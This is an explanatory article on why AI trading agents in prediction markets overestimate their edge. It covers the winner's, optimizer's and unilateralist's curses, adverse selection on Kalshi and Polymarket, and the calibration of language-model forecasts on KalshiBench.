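Staking in proportion to the apparent edge sets the dollars spent on each contract, whereas proper betting sets the number of contracts bought in proportion to that edge. A dollar buys more contracts when they are cheap, so the staking rule puts extra weight on long shots. In the two-contract example, 8 dollars on A and 2 on B would buy 16 contracts of A and 40 of B, for a return of 20%, compared with 38% for proper betting. But the agent in that example had a real edge on A. If an agent's largest disagreements with the market are mostly mistakes, as they seem to have been in this archive, proper betting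 would also put the most contracts on them.

Wang and colleagues also tried filtering the trades. When they dropped every forecast with an apparent edge below 5 points, the remaining 48 trades lost 9.3% at flat stakes, only slightly less than the 10.7% lost on all 58. Their full set of checks also rejected trades with outdated prices, low confidence, too few contracts on offer or too much money already on the same event. The 42 trades that passed, which are the ones in the earlier comparison, lost 4.7% at flat stakes but made a profit at quarter Kelly.

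That profit was 15.9% of the money staked. It stays between 12.7% and 19.0% when any single trade is left out, and its 95% confidence interval, 3.8% to 30.0%, is above zero. But the interval assumes that the trades are independent, and several markets in the archive depended on the same things, such as the price of oil. The evidence that the selection rules alone help is weaker, because the intervals for flat stakes with and without the rules overlap almost completely.

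An earlier archive of 90 trades, also selected by the agent, gained 10.9% at flat stakes. Its forecasts were much better, with a Brier score of 0.188 compared with 0.258 for the 42 trades, so better forecasts or easier questions may explain more of the difference in returns than any trading rule does. Together, the two archives gained 5.9%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The agent's live version also uses ordinary program code, which the language model cannot override, to limit risk. The code caps the money in each trade, in each event and overall, closes positions that have lost too much, and stops new trades after a large drawdown. The replay held every position until the event was settled or the study ended, so it did not test whether closing losing positions early would have helped.

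## The winner's curse: why the bets that look best are overestimated

An agent bets only on the few contracts where its estimate is furthest from the price. Those are also the contracts where it is most likely to have made a large mistake, so its bets are worth less on average than it thinks, even if its estimates are too high as often as too low across all the contracts it looks at.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where rivals' lower bids leave the item to whoever valued it most. An agent that scans many contracts makes a similar selection on its own when it picks the largest apparent edge. When several agents can each bet from a shared account, the most optimistic one decides for the group. The overestimate grows with the number of rival bidders, contracts scanned, or agents sharing the account.

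### Oil leases

In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on in an earlier sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and had asked them to prevent a repeat. Companies submitted sealed bids for each tract, and the highest bidder won. Economists call this a common-value auction because the oil in a tract is worth about the same to every company. Nobody knows that value in advance, so each company relies on its own geologists to estimate it.

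*On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers' hypothesis that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, and proves it in a more general form. The company's estimates may be right on average for all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, counts it as the curse whether the winner loses money or just makes less than it expected.

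Thaler also reports the engineers' figures for a 1969 sale in Alaska. The winning bids totaled 900 million dollars and the second-highest bids 370 million, so the winners could have paid less than half as much and still won. The gap shows how widely the companies' bids differed, though some companies may have bid low in the hope that nobody else would bid.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

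In a simple auction from *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a bidder with a correct estimate can lose money every time they win. The item is worth the sum of two amounts, each equally likely to be anything from $1 to $4. Ann sees one amount and Ben sees the other. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

Suppose Ann sees a 2. Ben's number averages 2.50, so she estimates that the item is worth $4.50 on average and bids that. If Ben reasons the same way, he bids his own number plus 2.50, so Ann wins only when his number is below 2. She then pays Ben's number plus 2.50 for an item worth Ben's number plus 2, and loses exactly 50 cents. Her estimate was right on average across all of Ben's possible numbers, but it is too high for the cases in which she wins. She should bid $4, twice her own number, which is what the item would be worth if Ben had also seen a 2.

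To see what happens with more bidders, suppose a tract is worth 50 million dollars and each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 million of that. The estimates of n companies divide this 40-million range into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The highest estimate is therefore one gap below the top of the range on average. If ε is the largest possible error, here 20 million, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of

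ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

If each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 million of the true value, the highest of n estimates is too high by an average of 20 million × (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is zero for a single company, 12 million for four companies and 15 million for seven. In *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin (2001) use this formula for the amount a bidder must subtract from its estimate to break even on average. Thaler quotes the oil engineers who first described the curse as saying that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "Ill." With 51 bidders, the correction is over 19 million.

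A rational bidder subtracts a further 2ε/(n + 1) to make a profit. This is 8 million with four bidders and 5 million with seven, so the total reduction is 20 million in both cases. With more bidders, more of the reduction corrects the estimate and less is profit.

A prediction market contract also has a common value, because it pays the same to whoever holds it. An agent that buys Yes at the asking price has valued it more highly than everyone who saw the offer and didn't take it. But the agent can't count those people, and some of them may have known more than it did.

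### Whether experience cures it

Kagel and Levin tested whether people learn to avoid the curse. Their bidders received private estimates, as in the lease example, and started with some cash, which grew or shrank with their results. After each auction they saw every bid, every estimate and the true value. In the first nine auctions, winners lost an average of $2.57, while the best strategy would have earned them $1.90. About 40% of the bidders went bankrupt.

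People who had already taken part in at least one such experiment made $4.32 per auction, out of a possible $7.48, in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost $0.54 per auction, because they bid more aggressively against more rivals when they needed to bid more cautiously. With still more experience, bidders usually made money, but much less than they could have.

Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that bidders who can lose only their starting cash have a good reason to bid too much. But Barry Lind and Charles Plott still found the curse when participants had agreed to work off any losses by photocopying and running errands. In another experiment, by Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin, managers of construction firms who bid for contracts at work did no better than students. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade that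 did not carry over to the laboratory.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 and 2025 bid in simulated auctions. In sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from the theoretical ideal by 0.1% to 1.4% on average, depending on the auction type. In common-value auctions where the winner paid its own bid, GPT-5-mini's bids were off by 30% and GPT-4o's by 60%. The models did not learn meaningfully when shown the results of earlier auctions.

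### The dispute over real auctions

It is harder to show that oil companies suffered from the curse. Thaler describes two studies of the same Gulf lease sales that reached different conclusions. Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen examined 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau used a lower discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, and concluded that the companies made a profit.

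Even so, Hendricks and his co-authors calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. The median company should have bid 68% of what it did, and Texaco only 15%. They also found losses in auctions with seven or more bidders. The winner's curse could explain those losses, but most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so companies may have allowed correctly for the competition they expected and then faced more.

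Other evidence suggests that companies understood the problem. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* found that companies bid less on tracts of very uncertain value when there were more bidders, as they should. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) argue in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* that fear of the curse can stop companies from bidding at all. Kagel and Levin mention a more cynical possibility, that oil companies complained about the curse to encourage each other to bid less. The laboratory evidence that people make this mistake is stronger than the evidence from lease data that experienced companies kept making it.

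### One agent choosing among many contracts

An agent can overestimate what it picks even without rivals. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect to get less than they estimated. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

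Suppose an agent scans contracts that are all fairly priced, looking only for underpriced Yes contracts. Its estimates have a typical error of 8 points, and the errors are unrelated to one another and follow a bell curve. The table shows the largest apparent edge the agent will find on average.

| Contracts scanned | Average largest apparent edge | Real edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 |
| 3 | 7 points | 0 |
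| 10 | 12 points | 0 |
| 100 | 20 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 26 points | 0 |

After scanning 100 contracts, the agent will typically find one that looks 20 points too cheap, and all 20 points are error. If it also looks for underpriced No contracts, the largest apparent edge rises to about 22 points.

Requiring a minimum edge doesn't solve the problem. If the agent bets only when its estimate differs from the price by at least 10 points, it will still find about 21 bets among the 100 contracts. Their apparent edge will average about 14 points, but the agent will lose the spread and the fee on all of them.

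The agent may still have picked the best option even though it overestimated that option's value, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for both the choice and the disappointment, in a correction to their original figures, which had understated the disappointment. When the true values of the three options are one typical error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are three typical errors apart, these figures are 98% and 0.07. A bettor in an accurate market is close to the worst case, because no contract is worth much more than its price. A bettor also has to decide whether to bet at all, and needs to know the size of the edge to do so.

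Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate before comparing them. For a bettor, this means moving each estimate towards the market price. If an agent is typically off by 8 points and the market by 2, the correct weight on the agent's own estimate is about 6%. The largest apparent edge among 100 contracts would average about 21 points, but only 1.2 points of that would be real, which is less than the cost of trading.

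If the agent gives its own estimate the right weight, it doesn't need to correct further for the number of contracts it scanned. A 21-point disagreement is worth 1.2 points on average whether the agent found it on the first contract or the hundredth. But if the agent gives its own estimate too much weight, the more contracts it scans, the more it overestimates its edge on the bets it picks.

Shrinking can also change which contract looks best. Suppose prices are typically off by 4 points. The agent sees a 15-point edge on an obscure contract, where its typical error is 12 points, and a 10-point edge on a familiar one, where its typical error is 4. The correct weights on its own estimates are 10% and 50%, so the expected edges are 1.5 points and 5 points. An agent that ranks contracts by apparent edge will tend to choose the ones it understands least.

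### Choosing the best of many backtests

An agent can make the same mistake when it chooses a strategy. A backtest calculates what a strategy would have earned on past data. If the agent tests a hundred strategies and keeps the best, that strategy's past profit is partly luck.

Gencay (2026) measured this in *What survives honest evaluation?* by having GPT-4.1 propose a hundred strategies for trading US shares. He judged them by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns vary. On data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares. On data from 2022 to 2025, which had played no part in the choice, its ratio fell to 0.18. It gained 4.7% over those four years, while holding the shares gained 40.8%. In the same test, the ratio of Claude Sonnet 5's best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

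Gencay corrects for the search with a formula from David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado. It estimates how good the best of N worthless strategies would look by luck alone:

threshold = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area under the curve to its left. For 100 strategies, the part in square brackets is about 2.5. Multiplying the 8-point error from the earlier example by 2.5 gives the same 20 points.

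Gencay's system had recorded 102 trials, which put the threshold at 1.21. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.48 above that. With five years of data, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√5, or 0.45, so the strategy was only about 1.1 standard errors above the threshold. That corresponds to 86% confidence, below the 95% that Gencay required.

A strategy that fails this test may still have value. In five smaller searches, none of the winning strategies had passed, yet each made between 26% and 33% on the later data. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data before its results are clearly distinguishable from luck. A strategy can also pass because it uses information from the future, which the correction for luck in the search cannot detect. Gencay planted one that used the next day's returns, and it passed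 easily with a Sharpe ratio of about 35.

The formula also depends on an accurate count of the trials. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) points out that AI agents face the optimizer's curse when they repeatedly revise a prompt or program and keep the version that scores best on a fixed set of tasks. If an agent tries forty versions of its forecasting prompt on past questions, it has run forty trials, even if it reports only the last one. The simplest check is to test the chosen version on new questions. If the agent then picks another version because of the result, those questions have become part of the search, and it needs new ones for the next check.

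For individual contracts, a standard correction is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of contracts. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 fairly priced contracts below 5%, the agent would allow each contract a 0.05% chance of one. If its typical error is 8 points, it would then need an apparent edge of about 26 points on a Yes contract before concluding that the price was wrong. The correction limits false alarms but does not estimate the size of the real edge, so the agent still has to shrink its estimate before deciding how much to stake.

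### When any one of several agents can act

Suppose five agents manage one owner's account, and any of them can buy a contract for it without asking the others. The contract costs 43.7 cents including the fee and half the spread, as in the running example. Each agent has a typical error of 8 points, their errors are unrelated, and each would buy if its estimate is above the cost. The table shows how often the account ends up with the contract under different rules.

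| Rule for buying | True probability 40% (a bad bet) | True probability 50% (a good bet) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides alone | 32% | 78% |
| Any one of the five can buy | 86% | over 99.9% |
| At least three must agree | 19% | 93% |
| All five must agree | 0.3% | 30% |
| The average of their estimates decides | 15% | 96% |

When any one agent can buy for the account, the account makes the bad bet 86% of the time, even though each agent alone would make it only 32% of the time. This happens because the most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether the account buys, and that estimate is usually too high.

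Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead. Everyone in their model wants what is best for the group, so the problem comes from errors of judgement and not from selfishness. If each of N agents has a chance r of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

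1 − (1 − r)^N.

If the action's true value is one typical error below zero, each agent's chance of acting, r, is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If all five agents must agree, they almost never make the bad bet, but they also miss the good one 70% of the time.

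Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to share evidence before deciding. If that is impractical, each agent can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, much as a careful bidder asks what an item would be worth if their bid won. Their model assumes that actions are as likely to be good as bad and that errors are as large as the typical value. Under these assumptions, an agent should act only if its estimate is more than 0.54 typical errors above zero when there are two agents, and more than 1 typical error above zero when there are four.

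Agents can also keep their own opinions but let a vote, an existing institution or one chosen member decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism. In the betting example, picking one agent in advance reduces the chance of the bad bet from 86% to 32%.

One objection is that people who acted against the majority are responsible for a lot of progress. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour people who acted alone, but reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that other pressures may have held people back too much in the past, in which case the curse would have partly corrected for them. *The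 Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes their concession about the historical record central to its case against the principle.

*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already instinctively conform about as much as they should. If so, a deliberate policy of conformity would correct for the same bias twice. Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who decided early that the action was a bad idea and never developed the means to take it.

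The objection from history is weaker for a shared betting account, where missing one good bet costs little and others will come along. The risk of correcting twice is more relevant, because agents that have already moved their estimates towards the price or towards each other need less additional caution. Copies of the same language model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, all five would always agree, and every rule in the table would make the bad bet 32% of the time. The curse would disappear, but voting would be no better than asking one agent. To check how far this applies, an owner can have every agent record its estimate before any of them bets, then compare the returns on bets that only one agent favoured with the returns on those that most favoured.

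## Adverse selection: what it means that someone takes the other side

Every bet on an exchange needs someone to take the other side, and that person may know something the agent doesn't. Adverse selection is the tendency to trade more often with people whose knowledge makes the trade a bad one. Like the winner's curse, it makes bets worth less than an unbiased estimate implies. The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse come from acting on the highest of several noisy estimates, but adverse selection can lower the value of a single bet, even with one bidder and a correct estimate, because the other trader chooses whether the bet takes place.

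*From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, describes six newly created Polymarket wallets that bought Yes on a US strike on Iran in the hours before the attack of 28 February 2026. They paid as little as 10 cents per contract and earned about 1.2 million dollars. One account first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. An agent that put the chance at 10% and sold Yes at 17 cents would have expected to gain 7 cents per contract and instead lost 83 cents. The timing doesn't prove that the buyers had inside information, but the agent would have lost the same amount whether or not they did.

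### Prices that allow for informed traders

Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985) works out the prices a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell, should quote when some customers know more than it does. In the model, the market maker has no costs, and competition reduces its average profit to zero.

In the simplest case, an event has a 50% chance. A share m of traders know the outcome, and they buy Yes if the event will happen and sell if it won't. The others buy or sell at random, for reasons of their own. (If everyone traded only on information, the no-trade theorem would apply and nobody would trade.) The chance that the next trader is a buyer is then

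m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2 if the event will happen, and (1 − m)/2 if it won't.

The two outcomes were equally likely to begin with, so once a buyer appears, the chance of the event is (1 + m)/2. The market maker should ask that price because it is the contract's expected value given that someone wants to buy. By the same reasoning, the market maker should bid (1 − m)/2.

If a fifth of traders are informed, the ask is 60 cents and the bid is 40. Of every five buyers at 60 cents, one is informed and costs the market maker 40 cents. The other four are uninformed and overpay by 10 cents each on average, which covers the loss. The uninformed traders pay for the informed ones through the spread. Glosten and Milgrom also show that the market can shut down if too many traders are informed and the others won't accept a wide spread.

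### An order that loses money when someone accepts it

Suppose an agent has better information than the market maker and correctly puts the chance of Yes at 55%. It posts an offer to buy Yes at 50 cents, which looks like an edge of 5 cents. A fifth of traders still know the outcome.

If a seller accepts, the agent should ask how likely a seller was in each case. When the event will happen, only the uninformed sell, so the chance of a seller is 0.4. When it won't, the chance is 0.6. The agent's new estimate is

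(0.55 × 0.4) ÷ (0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.6) = 0.22 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.45.

The agent has paid 50 cents for a contract worth about 45 cents. Its estimate of 55% was right before anyone accepted the order, but the agent has a bet only if someone accepts.

The agent could still use its better estimate by bidding less. The market maker bids 40 cents, so a bid of 42 would be the best on the exchange and earn about 3 cents on average each time someone accepted it. The right bid depends on what share of traders are informed. If 10% are, a bid of 50 cents breaks even, and if fewer are, it makes a profit. The calculation assumes that informed traders are certain of the outcome. If they only have a somewhat better estimate, the agent doesn't need to lower its bid as much.

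### Why large orders move the price

In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published a model of how the size of orders affects prices. One trader is informed, others buy and sell at random, and market makers see only the total. They cannot tell whose orders they are filling, so they set

price = starting price + λ × (contracts bought − contracts sold).

The slope, λ, is higher when the informed trader is likely to know something important, and lower when there is more random trading to hide that trader's orders. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) likewise explains that a trade's size affects the price because it changes what people think the asset is worth.

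Suppose every 100 contracts bought move the price up by 1 cent, and a trader knows that a 40-cent contract is worth 55 cents. Buying 1,500 contracts would push the price to 55 cents and leave no profit. The most profitable order is 750 contracts, which moves the price halfway, to 47.5 cents, and earns 7.5 cents per contract. An agent that wrongly believes the contract is worth 55 cents would place the same order. If the true probability is 47.5%, the agent makes nothing, while an order half the size would have earned 3.75 cents per contract.

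Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, estimated λ from Kalshi's trading records. They compared single-name markets, which concern one company or person and where a few insiders may know the answer, with markets on matters such as inflation or share indices. A net purchase of 1,000 contracts moved the price about 1 cent further in the single-name markets than in the others, and almost none of the movement reversed. Uninformed traders can also move a price. Weather markets had an even higher λ, which Bartlett and O'Hara attributed to orders on the side that turned out to be wrong.

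### Backtests that assume every order is filled

An order is filled when someone accepts it. Suppose the agent tests its 50-cent bid on 1,000 past markets like the one above, and one other trader arrives in each. Its estimate was right, so the event happened in 550 of them. But the bid would have been filled only in the markets where the other trader was selling.

| | Markets | Event happened | Profit from buying one contract in each |
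|---|---|---|---|
| A seller arrived and filled the order | 490 | 220 (45%) | −$25 |
| A buyer arrived, so the order stayed unfilled | 510 | 330 (65%) | +$75, which the agent never receives |
| Backtest that assumes every order is filled | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | +$50 |

The backtest shows a profit of 5 cents per contract for a strategy that loses 5 cents on each contract the agent actually gets. All the apparent profit comes from orders nobody would have accepted.

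*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) provides a more realistic test, built from recorded Kalshi order books. A posted order joins the queue behind the offers already at that price and is filled only if enough recorded trades reach it. The small language model GPT-4.1-nano had fill rates of 72% and 66% on two of the four events. The test leaves out delays in sending orders, and a replay of old trades cannot show how other traders would have reacted to the agent. A simpler precaution is to assume that the agent pays the full asking price and gets no more contracts than were on offer.

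### Why slow agents get the bad trades

The same problem arises when everyone gets the news but some get it sooner. Suppose the agent has posted its 50-cent bid and an announcement is due. Good news would raise the chance to 80% and bad news would lower it to 30%. Both are equally likely, so the agent's 55% estimate is correct. Nobody sells to the agent at 50 cents if the news is good, but if it is bad, faster traders sell to it before it can cancel, and it loses 20 cents per contract. An agent that earns 5 cents per contract in quiet periods needs to buy four contracts then to make up for each one it buys after bad news.

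Tetlock (2007), in *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?*, found this pattern on TradeSports, an exchange for contracts on sports and financial events. He could not observe news, so he used bursts of trading as a sign of it. When the last three trades had come within a minute of each other during the event, traders who had posted the offers lost more than 1% on average. In quiet periods before the event, they gained 0.77% on sports contracts and 1.12% on financial ones. Posting offers was therefore profitable as long as traders withdrew them before others traded on the news.

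A language model may need minutes to search for news and reason about it, and Arora and Malpani's agent acted only once every five minutes. An agent this slow should cancel its posted orders before a scheduled announcement and avoid posting any during a live event.

Traders can also lose by being slow to understand what they have heard. Bartlett and O'Hara describe a Kalshi contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call in January 2026. About three minutes in, a co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes rose to roughly 90 cents. But the rules required the exact phrase "Warner Bros". Over the next 40 minutes, traders who had noticed this bought No, and the price of Yes fell below 40 cents. The traders whose posted offers they accepted lost $85,407 during the call.

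### Who wins on Kalshi and Polymarket

Despite these dangers, people who post offers on Kalshi (makers) do better than people who accept them (takers). Bürgi and colleagues found much larger average losses for takers, partly because takers bought more of the very cheap contracts that did worst. On contracts costing 50 cents or more, makers earned 2.6% on average. Bartlett and O'Hara, who measured profits in cents and ignored fees, found that makers gained 0.82 cents per contract in the broad markets and 1.91 cents in the single-name markets, where informed trading is most common.

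The spread is too narrow to explain this. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, if a fifth of traders were informed, a maker would need to quote 10 cents above and below a 50-cent midpoint to break even. The actual distance averaged about 3 cents, which is enough only if no more than 6% of traders are informed. Bartlett and O'Hara's explanation is that other takers pay too much for Yes. In single-name markets, contracts priced in the forties resolved Yes only 37% of the time.

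One of these markets was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. According to the Wall Street Journal, his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity traded on them by buying No. The price of Yes fell sharply. Makers still gained $29,274 over the life of the market, because people without this information had bought so much Yes.

An agent that only sells Yes to these optimists may earn more, but it takes more risk. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that taking only that side of the makers' trades would have earned 9.91 million dollars across the single-name markets, compared with 4.58 million for both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and every market in the worst fifth resolved Yes. Some of the people buying Yes in those markets probably knew that the event would happen.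 Makers who also bid for Yes had some protection, because they had bought Yes cheaply from people who underestimated the chance of the event.

The pattern on Polymarket is similar. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades and found that successful traders tend to post offers while unsuccessful ones accept them. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined about a day of trading in five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Makers, the traders who post offers, gained $45,300 after fees, and ordinary traders lost $66,700. Persistently active makers earned 91% of their profit from contracts they held until the market settled, and less than 9% from buying and selling before then.

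The Della Vedova study that Quantpedia summarises also compares automated traders with people. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million because they bought at better prices. Someone who buys at 85 cents can be right 80% of the time and still lose money. Bots bought more than eight days before the outcome on average, and casual traders about three days before, when prices had often already moved. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this timing.

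Profits are also very concentrated. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. For the US midterm elections in November 2026, CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* put the top 1% of accounts' share of profits at 91%, or about $23 million. But these groups were selected by profit, so they include lucky traders, especially in an election, where many races often swing together. A study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, which LeCompte summarises in *Wisdom of a Few?*, instead looked for skill by comparing accounts' trades with random ones. It classed 3.1% of accounts as skilled traders and 0.1% as market makers, and together they took over 30% of the profits. Only 44% of the skilled traders remained skilled in later data.

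### What records of profit and loss cannot show

A trading record shows that someone lost money but not why. A taker who loses may have forecast badly, arrived late, paid too much in fees, or traded with someone better informed. The taker may also have been hedging or betting for fun. Makers who profit at settlement may have known more than others, or may just have bought from people willing to sell too cheaply. Della Vedova's results favour the second explanation for bots, since their choice of side was no better than chance.

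The categories are rough too. According to LeCompte, Della Vedova counts a wallet as a bot if it makes more than 50 trades a day or 1,000 in total, which would include some very active people. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. Kalshi's public records don't identify accounts across markets. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) concludes that professionals take most of the profits there, but treating makers as professionals isn't enough to establish that. Kalshi has said that large institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids, and that some of its smaller market makers are individuals.

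A losing taker would not necessarily profit by posting offers instead. Makers may do better because patient and skilled traders prefer to post. The trade records also leave out every offer that nobody accepted, so they don't show what makers missed.

An agent can keep that information for its own orders by recording each one's estimate and price, whether it was filled, and whether the event happened. In the example above, the event happened in 45% of the markets where the order was filled and 65% of those where it wasn't. A gap that large would usually be visible after about 200 independent orders, and would be a reason for the agent to bid lower or stop posting offers in that kind of market.

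## How overconfident AI models are when they forecast

How much weight an agent should give its own estimate depends on how large its errors usually are compared with the market's. An overconfident agent underestimates its own errors, so it gives its estimate too much weight and bets too often, too heavily, or both.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The trouble with overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated three mistakes that researchers had all called overconfidence. People overestimate when they think they did better than they did, and overplace when they wrongly think they are better than others. They are overprecise when they are too sure of their beliefs, so their error margins are too narrow. In one of Moore and Healy's examples, people are at least 90% sure they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above 5.

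Overplacement mainly affects the choice to bet, because an agent that thinks it knows better than the market treats every disagreement with the price as a chance to profit. Overprecision mainly affects the stake, but it can also lead the agent to make a bet it should not make. The earlier agent, which is typically off by 8 points in a market that is typically off by 2, should give its own estimate a weight of 6%, too little to justify buying the 40-cent contract. If the agent thinks its typical error is only 2 points, the weight rises to 50% and the Kelly stake, before costs, rises to 12.5% of the bankroll. Overestimation acts more slowly, because an agent that remembers its past forecasts as better than they were will trust the next one too much.

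The three kinds of overconfidence don't always occur together. On difficult tasks, people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did better than others. A contract that looks easy to judge may therefore be especially tempting to bet on. Moore and Healy found overprecision to be more persistent than the other two.

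The best-known evidence of what overconfidence may cost human investors comes from *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000), which studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%. Over six years at those rates, a dollar grows to $1.91 for the heaviest traders and $2.69 in the market. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain why people traded so much, although account records don't show what the households believed.

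### How to compute calibration error

To measure overprecision in a set of forecasts, researchers sort them into groups by stated probability and compare each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum of (share of forecasts in the group × |average forecast − share that happened|).

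The table shows this for Claude Opus 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested it and four other models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions.

| Average forecast | Share that happened | Number of forecasts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 19.4% | 36 | −14.0 |
| 15.1% | 18.8% | 32 | −3.7 |
| 24.8% | 33.3% | 42 | −8.5 |
| 35.9% | 35.5% | 31 | +0.4 |
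| 43.9% | 33.3% | 36 | +10.6 |
| 56.6% | 35.3% | 34 | +21.3 |
| 64.1% | 72.4% | 29 | −8.3 |
| 75.1% | 54.2% | 24 | +20.9 |
| 85.4% | 68.8% | 16 | +16.6 |
| 94.6% | 70.0% | 20 | +24.6 |

Claude's forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by a weighted average of 12.0 percentage points in either direction. The forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events that Claude put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and those it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time.

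The calibration error depends on how the forecasts are grouped and on luck. With five wider groups, the same forecasts have an error of 0.103. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made these 300 forecasts would typically score about 0.06, because the events in each group would, by chance, happen slightly more or less often than expected.

### KalshiBench

The KalshiBench questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Nel gave each model only the question and its rules, and instructed it to be calibrated. All five models were overconfident. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

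| Model | Reported calibration error | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

The reported error for GPT-5.2 is almost certainly too high. The model was supposed to give the probability of Yes, but 299 of its 300 answers were above 50%. If those were all forecasts of Yes, it would have been right about 41% of the time, but Nel reports 65.3% accuracy. GPT-5.2 evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident and correct No counted as a large error. The same problem seems to have affected three other models to a lesser degree. The last column avoids it by comparing confidence in the chosen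 answer with how often that answer was right, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Nel concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, based mainly on GPT-5.2, which reasoned at the greatest length and had the largest error. On the safer measure, the three models that Nel lists as using enhanced or extended reasoning (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2) are still the most overconfident. But the models come from different companies and may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning was the cause. A fair test would vary the amount of reasoning within one model.

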